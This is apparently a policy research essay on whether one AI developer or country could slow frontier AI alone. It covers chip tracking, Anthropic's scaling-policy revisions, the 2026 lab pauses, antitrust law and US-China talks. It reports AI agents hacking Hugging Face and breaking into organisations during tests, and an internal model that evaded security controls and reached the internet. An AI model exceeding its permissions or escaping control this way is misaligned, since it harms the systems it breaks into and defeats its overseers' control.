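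Nvidia's own location-tracking tool covers more than 100,000 processors, and the company will require some overseas cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is under 3 percent of the roughly 3.7 million AI chips that the institute estimates Nvidia sold in 2025. The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would legally require chipmakers to track their chips' locations, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It would not cover Chinese chips, which a treaty would have to include.

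The two sides would also need to know how chips are being used, as well as where they are. A chip in a declared data centre may be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Enforcing the AI Futures Project's rule that only 5 percent of compute may go to making models more capable would require telling these uses apart. An inspector could examine a sample of the jobs a data centre had run and repeat parts of them to check that the records were accurate. Researchers have proposed ways to do this without exposing a company's secrets, but the United States and China have no arrangement to use them on each other.

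Finding the data centres is easier, at least for now. A site that draws tens of megawatts shows up in satellite images and power records, and analysts already estimate the capacity of the largest. For instance, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. As the last table shows, finding them gets harder when the same capability needs only one megawatt. Inspectors would then need a reliable count of the chips factories had produced, which is easier to start before millions more have shipped.

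### Whether companies could leave the United States

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could easily stop AI companies from moving abroad to escape a strict American law, and probably would. Moving controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company still owns them, so existing export rules apply. A separate emergency law lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, which could stop transfers of money and of the models themselves. The president could do both without a vote in Congress, whereas taking over a company would probably require one.

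A company could hardly leave the United States in secret, since the move would involve hundreds of employees and perhaps millions of chips. It could instead start again abroad with whoever was willing to come, but it would lose its American data centres, investors and banks, and the US government could press chipmakers not to supply it. Redwood Research thinks the company would then lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead.

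The argument counts against the claim that a national limit would merely move these companies elsewhere. It depends on the government wanting to keep them, and both parties have said they do. It doesn't show that Washington would pass a strict law, and individual researchers could still leave.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A government that cannot keep chips from its rival might threaten to damage the rival's project instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers are already close to a standoff based on such threats, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival nearing AI strong enough to dominate it would have good reason to interfere. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. Each state knows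 that the other could do this, so neither tries to get decisively ahead.

If they are right, a state that slows down still has some recourse against a rival that continues. They want governments to state clearly what would provoke an attack, to build data centres away from cities, and to allow inspections that reduce the risk of a mistaken attack.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. A nuclear attack is obvious, but AI improves gradually, and satellites may not be able to detect a better training method. So a state could attack too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. The damage may not last either, because a developer can keep copies of its models in many places and resume work on other chips.

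The threat must also be believable. Suppose a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm, and sabotage would cut the chance of that success from 60 to 40 percent. The attack would prevent 20 units of expected harm. If the state expects retaliation to do 30 units of harm, it will not attack, and its rival can work that out. Retaliation by a nuclear power could do far more harm than that.

The argument made by Hendrycks and his co-authors doesn't require sabotage to be certain, since even a moderate chance of losing a hundred-billion-dollar data centre could discourage a state from racing. I find this more convincing for the largest and most visible projects than for smaller ones spread over many sites. Sabotage also doesn't stop the saboteur from building the same system, so it works as restraint only if both sides face the threat.

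### Who "someone" is

Taken literally, the claim that anyone could build the next frontier system is false, because building one takes tens of thousands of chips that almost nobody can buy without the consent of the United States and its partners. The claim becomes more plausible a few years after each advance, as methods improve and open models spread. Chip controls can therefore delay a given capability but probably cannot prevent it permanently.

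When applied to a few competing companies, the argument holds as long as governments don't intervene. If one American company stopped, others would still have enough chips to continue. But the leading companies all operate under American law and could not easily escape it, so their competition doesn't show that the American government couldn't stop them all.

Besides the United States, China is the only country with both the AI developers and the means to make its own chips, even if only a few. If the United States stopped, China would probably build the same AI later than the United States would have, and how much later depends partly on how many chips the United States lets it have.

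## What AI companies did when caution was costly

If one leading American company holds back, the others still have the chips to continue, so the result depends on what they choose to do. Companies have held back several times since 2021, usually only in part and for a few weeks or months. How their rivals responded is the most direct evidence of whether competitors replace a cautious company, follow it or speed up.

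### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Google demonstrated a fluent chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not open it to the public, largely because managers feared that false or offensive answers would damage the company's reputation. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research first. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's managers declared a "code red", and by the end of March 2023 Google and Anthropic had both released chatbots.

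A competitor went ahead, and the other two gave up their restraint within four months, which largely fits the inevitability argument. But 18 months passed between Google's demonstration and ChatGPT's release. If Google could have launched something similar in 2021, its caution may have kept chatbots from the public for over a year. The episode therefore supports the premise that others will go ahead more strongly than the premise that they will do so quickly. Both companies also kept building better models while they held back products, so the episode provides little evidence about stopping development.

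### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more formal promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

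The policy also contained an escape clause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy institute, trace how it widened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that this would add little to the danger its rival was already causing. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

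Version 3.0, released in February 2026, changed Anthropic's default level of protection. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high level and could lower it if competitors were careless, but now starts from a lower level and adds protection if competitors do so too or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped the promise to pause.

The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), justifies this with the inevitability argument. It warns that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy adds that this has not yet happened, so Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise because of a prediction about its rivals.

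Anthropic also had practical reasons. It admits that its danger thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. That made it hard to persuade others to act. One company might also have been unable to achieve the next level of safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

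Anthropic never had to pause under its old promise. It introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 and found the burden reasonable. In the same month, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, saying that the dangers did not require it.

Other companies followed Anthropic's example where doing so required little sacrifice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so in all. California, New York and the European Union later wrote the idea into their rules. This counts against the premise that one company's restraint doesn't influence others. But the other companies copied a document and some safeguards, and Anthropic never made a pause requiring major sacrifice that they could have copied.

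### What Anthropic now promises about competitors

An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which competitors' conduct would change what Anthropic does.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
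| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' protection, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

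The first promise amounts to burning a lead, and the second is a form of conditional restraint. Neither covers a close race with one careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build such a model, and only one of the rivals can show that its model is safe. The first promise does not require Anthropic to delay, because Anthropic has no lead. The second does not either, because it applies only if every competitor is careful.

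Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it continues despite a high overall risk, partly on the grounds that other companies' AI poses similar dangers anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse in private, but it can still use that excuse.

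### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards and to give legislators tested rules to adopt. He thinks the old thresholds had begun to do harm. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next ones within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. Staff therefore had a reason to argue that a model fell just short of a threshold, which made honest risk assessment harder.

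Karnofsky also expects a lone pause to backfire. He believes that some companies close behind the frontier would see it as an opportunity and find it easier to raise money and recruit, while Anthropic would look alarmist. He argues that a company that is winning is in a better position to propose that everyone stop. He accepts that a lone pause might become the right choice, but doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances well enough in advance to promise one. His forecast deserves some weight because he knows the industry well, but he works for Anthropic and declines to name the rivals he has in mind.

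Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third option because the second would have tempted Anthropic to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause, but they think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and that a report admitting high risk will not cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as the precedent. They argue that if the problem really is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

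Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, is mainly concerned with trust. He reports that Anthropic employees repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people relied on this when deciding whether to support or work for the company. Employees had also given outsiders the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. He objects that broken promises make agreements between companies harder to reach, and that a company that endorses the logic of racing encourages everyone else to race. He does not, however, want Anthropic to carry out a pause that makes no sense merely because it once promised one.

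The simple case against a lone pause includes what Anthropic would lose by keeping its promise but leaves out this loss. A conditional agreement, like the trust dilemma described earlier, also depends on whether rivals believe what Anthropic says it will do. If abandoning the pledge made rivals less likely to believe Anthropic, it weakened the kind of joint restraint that Anthropic says it wants.

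### Competitor clauses elsewhere

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow themselves to respond to careless rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it relax its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must still be stronger than the other developer's.

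Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends safeguards for the whole industry. It says these will protect society only if all the relevant companies provide similar protection, and that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

OpenAI's clause sets the clearest minimum level of protection, because the company cannot simply lower its safeguards to match a rival's. Google DeepMind's clause doesn't specify what a competitor must do for it to apply, or how far Google DeepMind could lower its own protections. Anthropic's policy gives the most detail on what the company would do if its competitors were careful.

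All three companies therefore state in their safety policies that a careful company may need to adjust to careless ones. Such clauses can spread an improvement once one company makes it, but they achieve nothing if each company waits for the others to begin.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic asked for the joint restraint that its policy sets as a precondition. In June it published *When AI builds itself*, about the prospect of AI that designs its own successor, which the company calls "not inevitable". Anthropic offered to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It also wrote, as quoted earlier, that a lone pause would only change the front-runner. Channel Insider quotes the passage as saying that such a pause "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less".

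Anthropic's remark about the front-runner is true when the pause is long or the lead is small, but a company that gives up only part of its lead stays in front unless its rival speeds up.

The employees' appeal for pacing tools appeared on 28 July as an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the list that day had 1,134 signatures, nearly a quarter anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

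The number of insiders who say this is good evidence that the pressure is real and that they would welcome a joint slowdown. It is weaker evidence that one company slowing down alone would fail, because none of them had seen a leading company try a long slowdown.

The table sets each step beside what competitors did at about the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Who held back or made an offer | What other companies did |
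|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release | OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 4 June | Anthropic offered to pause if others verifiably did | No joint pause had followed by early December |
| July and August | OpenAI paused some training after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face | Anthropic paused some riskier training; xAI released Grok 4.6 |
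| 12 September | Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company | OpenAI promised to do the same |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| 30 November | Anthropic disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence, without a matching delay |

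The summer pauses were narrow. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during tests, so it had a reason to pause regardless of what OpenAI did.

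Six days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. That Sunday its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports.

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: lasting access to each company for outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company copying another's restraint, though outside evaluation does not by itself slow AI development.

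OpenAI's second pause was broader. It stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after an internal model evaded security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position, but the report gives no figure. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. Google announced its new flagship two days later. OpenAI was launching products again by 6 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

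### Anthropic's delay in November

The most informative case so far is Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. It would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved the model's security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the estimates given earlier, leading models kept their advantage for 7 to 15 weeks, so a six-week delay could use up most of a short lead or less than half of a long one.

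Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 further transfers were under way, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January.

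*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. This delays progress only slightly. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the previous one did, waiting 14 days to use it loses 14 × (1 − 1/1.2), or about 2.3 days of progress. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which under the same assumption would lose 10 to 15 days of progress per model.

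Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical of Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in a filing of 26 October, before its stock market listing. It released new models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day. The post still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The filing also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors, so the company evidently expects restraint to put it at some disadvantage.

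The date of the filing also doesn't establish whether OpenAI influenced Anthropic. Anthropic had chosen the delay by 26 October, about a month after OpenAI's larger pause. It may have been responding to OpenAI's example, to the same worrying evidence about AI agents, or only to its own security problems. Amodei's explanation best fits the security problems, but he would have little reason to credit a competitor.

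The AI Futures Project, whose proposals for pacing appeared earlier, thinks Anthropic should go much further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei, who still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland believes making superintelligence safe will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then slowly.

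### Why these pauses settle little

Competitors kept releasing models through every pause in the table. These releases do not show that competitors ignored the pauses or sped up in response, because a company needs months to train, test and prepare a model. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon days after OpenAI's pause, it had surely built most of the system before the pause began. Decisions about future training, such as how many chips each company assigns to its next model, would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

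Every developer learned from the attack on Hugging Face that its own agents might do the same, so two companies that slowed down that summer may have been reacting to the same news rather than to each other. OpenAI also gave up less by pausing than a company that pauses voluntarily would, because it had to repair its security anyway and customers may not have wanted a model that exceeded its permissions.

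A six-week delay is also too short to show a clear effect. The leads of recent models varied by eight weeks from shortest to longest, so a competitor could catch up six weeks sooner than expected for reasons unrelated to the delay. In a useful test, a leading company would stop for much longer, without an incident to explain it, and let outsiders confirm that it had stopped. Anthropic's delay meets only the condition about incidents.

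The record so far suggests that companies can pause for weeks and stay in business, which counts against the strongest claims that competition makes any restraint impossible. Companies have copied each other's easy commitments more readily than the demanding ones. It is still unknown whether rivals would stop too if the leader stopped for a year, or race past it, and the estimates of delay given earlier don't resolve this.

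### Whether companies may agree to stop

Even companies that wanted to stop together might break American competition law by agreeing to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they normally condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

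The risk depends on the design. Felstead takes as his example a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a company pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its competitors then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. He compares three versions:

- **Voluntary pauses.** Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement.
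- **A shared auditor.** Each company signs a separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
- **A formal agreement.** The companies promise one another to stop. This carries the greatest risk.

The features that would make a pause reliable also make it legally dangerous. To trust each other, companies need firm promises, inspections and penalties for cheating, all of which help a prosecutor prove that an agreement exists. Altman's public promise to match Amodei's seems closest to a voluntary pause, which is safer in court but easier to abandon.

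A safety defense might not succeed in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states, whatever the federal government promised.

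Antitrust law therefore gives companies both a real reason and a convenient excuse not to sign a joint pause. It does not stop a company from pausing alone or asking for a law that binds them all. If Congress required developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, they would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Felstead saw no sign in June that such a law was close. By the end of November, Amodei was asking Congress to write his speed limit into law, and OpenAI wanted common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones.

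## What Washington and Beijing say about slowing down

If Congress set a speed limit for American developers, they would no longer have to fear falling behind each other, but they would still have to consider China. The earlier estimates concern what Chinese companies could do during a United States slowdown. It is harder to know what the Chinese government would choose to do, because the United States has never slowed its frontier developers by law. The evidence consists of officials' statements, their policies and a few actions both governments took in late 2026.

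### Washington's case for staying ahead

Soon after Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, several American leaders rejected the idea. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the companies should answer for what they build, but that the United States had to stay ahead. Qi (2026) relays both remarks from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

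In these remarks, all three assumed that China would continue. Trump also said that the United States led "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", which makes a slowdown look safer. By the earlier calculation, a 12-month lead would still be six months after a year at half speed, even if China's progress didn't depend on America's at all. The fear of losing the lead makes more sense for people who accept the shorter estimates of four to nine months.

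Bessent gave a different reason in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he thinks American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Attackers already have these models, so the threat would remain even if China stopped developing AI tomorrow. But the threat is mainly a reason to give defenders access to strong AI, and existing American models could meet some of that need during a slowdown.

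Johnson's objection does not apply to the joint limit that Krueger and Yudkowsky want, because the American lead would stay roughly the same if both countries stopped and neither cheated. Amodei said the "toughest dilemma" for his proposal was that China might refuse to slow down. Some in Congress want to go further than Amodei. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

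Trump has been less consistent than his remark about brakes suggests. He told NBC in November that he and Xi agreed some minimal limits on AI would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, on the Hong Kong site HK01. The next day he announced "joint guardrails" and added that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence), according to Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. These statements are all compatible with supporting only rules too light to slow anyone down.

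### What Chinese officials and scientists have said

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the American debate. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. In the remarks Qi reports, he did not say what China would do if the United States slowed down.

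Qi's article in the state-run newspaper Global Times presents the American slowdown proposals as an attempt to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that American companies wanted everyone else to slow down because Chinese models were improving so fast. He predicted that no company would slow down, since "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Americans who argue that AI will be built anyway say much the same about China.

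The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei asked Washington for tighter chip controls and action against distillation alongside slower progress at home. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a plan to keep China behind while American companies slowed down. Beijing might respond differently to a proposal that didn't include new restrictions on China. Still, Ma is an outside commentator, and the other experts in the article study trade, so their opinions are weak evidence of what the government intends.

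Guo's response is weak evidence against the theory that China is waiting to exploit an American slowdown. A government with that plan would have a reason to welcome the idea of a slowdown, or at least to keep quiet. But he may have thought that no slowdown was coming and that there was nothing to gain by encouraging one.

Senior Chinese officials talk about the danger of losing control of AI. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Six days earlier, his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had asked for more dialogue on AI while objecting to treating technology as a security matter, according to *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) by the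 Vietnamese state broadcaster VOV. 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said countries should not form closed and exclusive groups on AI when she was asked about a declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries.

Some Chinese scientists have gone much further. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Yao later signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The concern therefore has eminent supporters in China,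 but their signatures don't show how common it is among Chinese researchers or whether the people who allocate chips and money share it.

### What Chinese policy restricts and promotes

China regulates AI products more tightly than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Developers that do not offer their systems to the public in China are exempt, so a company can train a very powerful model and use it internally without breaking the rules.

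These rules suggest that Beijing could fairly easily enforce a slowdown if it wanted one. Its regulators already deal with all the main developers and can keep a product off the market. But they built the system mostly to control what the public sees, and little in it suggests that Beijing wants to limit how capable AI becomes.

China's economic plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching human-level AI first. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, set targets for adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar products to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. If the most powerful models were limited, a country with these priorities could still put existing models into factories and hospitals, so it may lose less than a country that expects the winner to take everything.

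Even so, Chinese companies have not given up on building frontier AI. DeepSeek has long described human-level AI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company ultimately aimed for superintelligence. Better models would also make the government's adoption targets easier to reach.

China's international proposals combine safety with access to the technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, and Chinese officials have repeatedly said that poorer countries should share in the benefits. A treaty that limited new training and left chip controls in place would conflict with the goal of wider access. China would probably demand easier access to chips as part of any deal, which would weaken the advantage the United States would want to keep in case the deal failed.

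### The dialogue agreed in September

The two governments have at least begun to discuss AI risks. American and Chinese officials met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks did not become regular. The two sides held a new exchange in September 2026, during their eighth round of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

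A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue. The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese side called it the "China-US AI dialogue" (Global Times, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026). Asked about the American term, China's Foreign Ministry said that it respected the other side's wording, but it did not adopt the term (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Both sides said the forum's purpose was to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI.

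Washington and Beijing also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Bessent had said before the summit that the risks under discussion included AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The White House document did not explain how the channel would operate, who would run it or which incidents it would cover, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

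In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also made clear that the competition would continue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

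None of this limits the development of AI, but shared tests could help with a later agreement. Two countries can hardly promise to stop when a model becomes dangerous unless they agree on how to tell that it has. The channel could also carry warnings. If a Chinese developer's agents attacked outside computers, as OpenAI's did in July, an early report might persuade American officials that both countries face the same problem.

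Bessent said the presidents also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. The agreement resembles a November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both concern how armies use AI, and a country could honour both while building more capable systems as fast as possible.

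*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It covers only the preparations, so it doesn't establish that the meeting took place or produced anything. It adds that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round. Both are senior enough to trade chip sales for AI limits if their leaders wanted to. But because the same officials handle tariffs and export controls, a trade dispute could easily disrupt the AI talks.

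Such a dispute was already under way. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department announced its restrictions on rented chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump had also said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" with China on AI, on the grounds that a country in the lead doesn't share. Mutual inspections would be hard to start from that position.

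### Three ways China might respond

The first possibility is that China would follow an American slowdown because its leaders also fear losing control of AI. Xi's remarks, the scientists' warnings and China's existing rules all fit this possibility. An American slowdown would also remove some of the pressure on China to hurry. But the record contains no Chinese offer to slow down, with or without conditions, and leaders who want AI under human control may still think their own engineers can keep it there.

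The second is that China would use the time to catch up. It has delayed imports of American chips to build up its own industry, and its companies keep releasing strong models. Its officials oppose almost every American measure that would hold the country back. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government willing to accept a joint limit might do all the same things. It would want to depend less on a hostile supplier and could bargain better from a stronger position.

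The third possibility is that China would slow down only under an agreement it could verify. This fits its calls for coordination, its suspicion that American companies want others to stop first, and the trust dilemma described earlier. But neither government has publicly described the dialogue as a negotiation over limits, and Chinese officials have not said what inspections they would accept.

On this evidence, the third reading seems somewhat more likely than the first, mainly because Chinese officials often complain about American motives when they talk about AI's risks. There is much less reason to prefer it to the second. Different people in China may also want different things, and a serious accident could quickly change the government's view.

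If the United States slows down alone, China continues at first under both the second and third readings. The two differ on what an offer of joint restraint would achieve. If the third is right, Johnson could be right that China wouldn't follow a moratorium but wrong to conclude that no slowdown is possible.

### What would tell these possibilities apart

Official statements reveal little when a government would make them whatever it intended. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a 30 percent chance to the first reading, that China would follow. If a government that would follow has a 95 percent chance of calling for human control of AI, and one that wouldn't has a 90 percent chance, hearing that call raises the estimate only to 31 percent. If China limited its own developers' training early, that would be stronger evidence. If the chance of such a limit were 40 percent for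 a government that would follow and 5 percent for one that wouldn't, seeing it would raise the estimate from 30 to 77 percent. An act that requires a government to give something up should therefore count for more than another speech.

The table lists what each reading predicts in three situations.

| Situation | China fears loss of control and follows | China uses the time to catch up | China wants a verified agreement |
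|---|---|---|---|
| The United States slows down alone | Regulators limit training at Chinese companies | Companies continue or speed up | Companies continue while officials seek terms |
| The United States offers a joint limit with inspections | China accepts, perhaps after slowing down already | China refuses, or keeps talking while it builds | China bargains over the inspections and then admits inspectors |
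| A Chinese developer's agents escape its control | Officials warn Washington and halt similar work | Officials hide the incident if they can | Officials share information if Washington does too |

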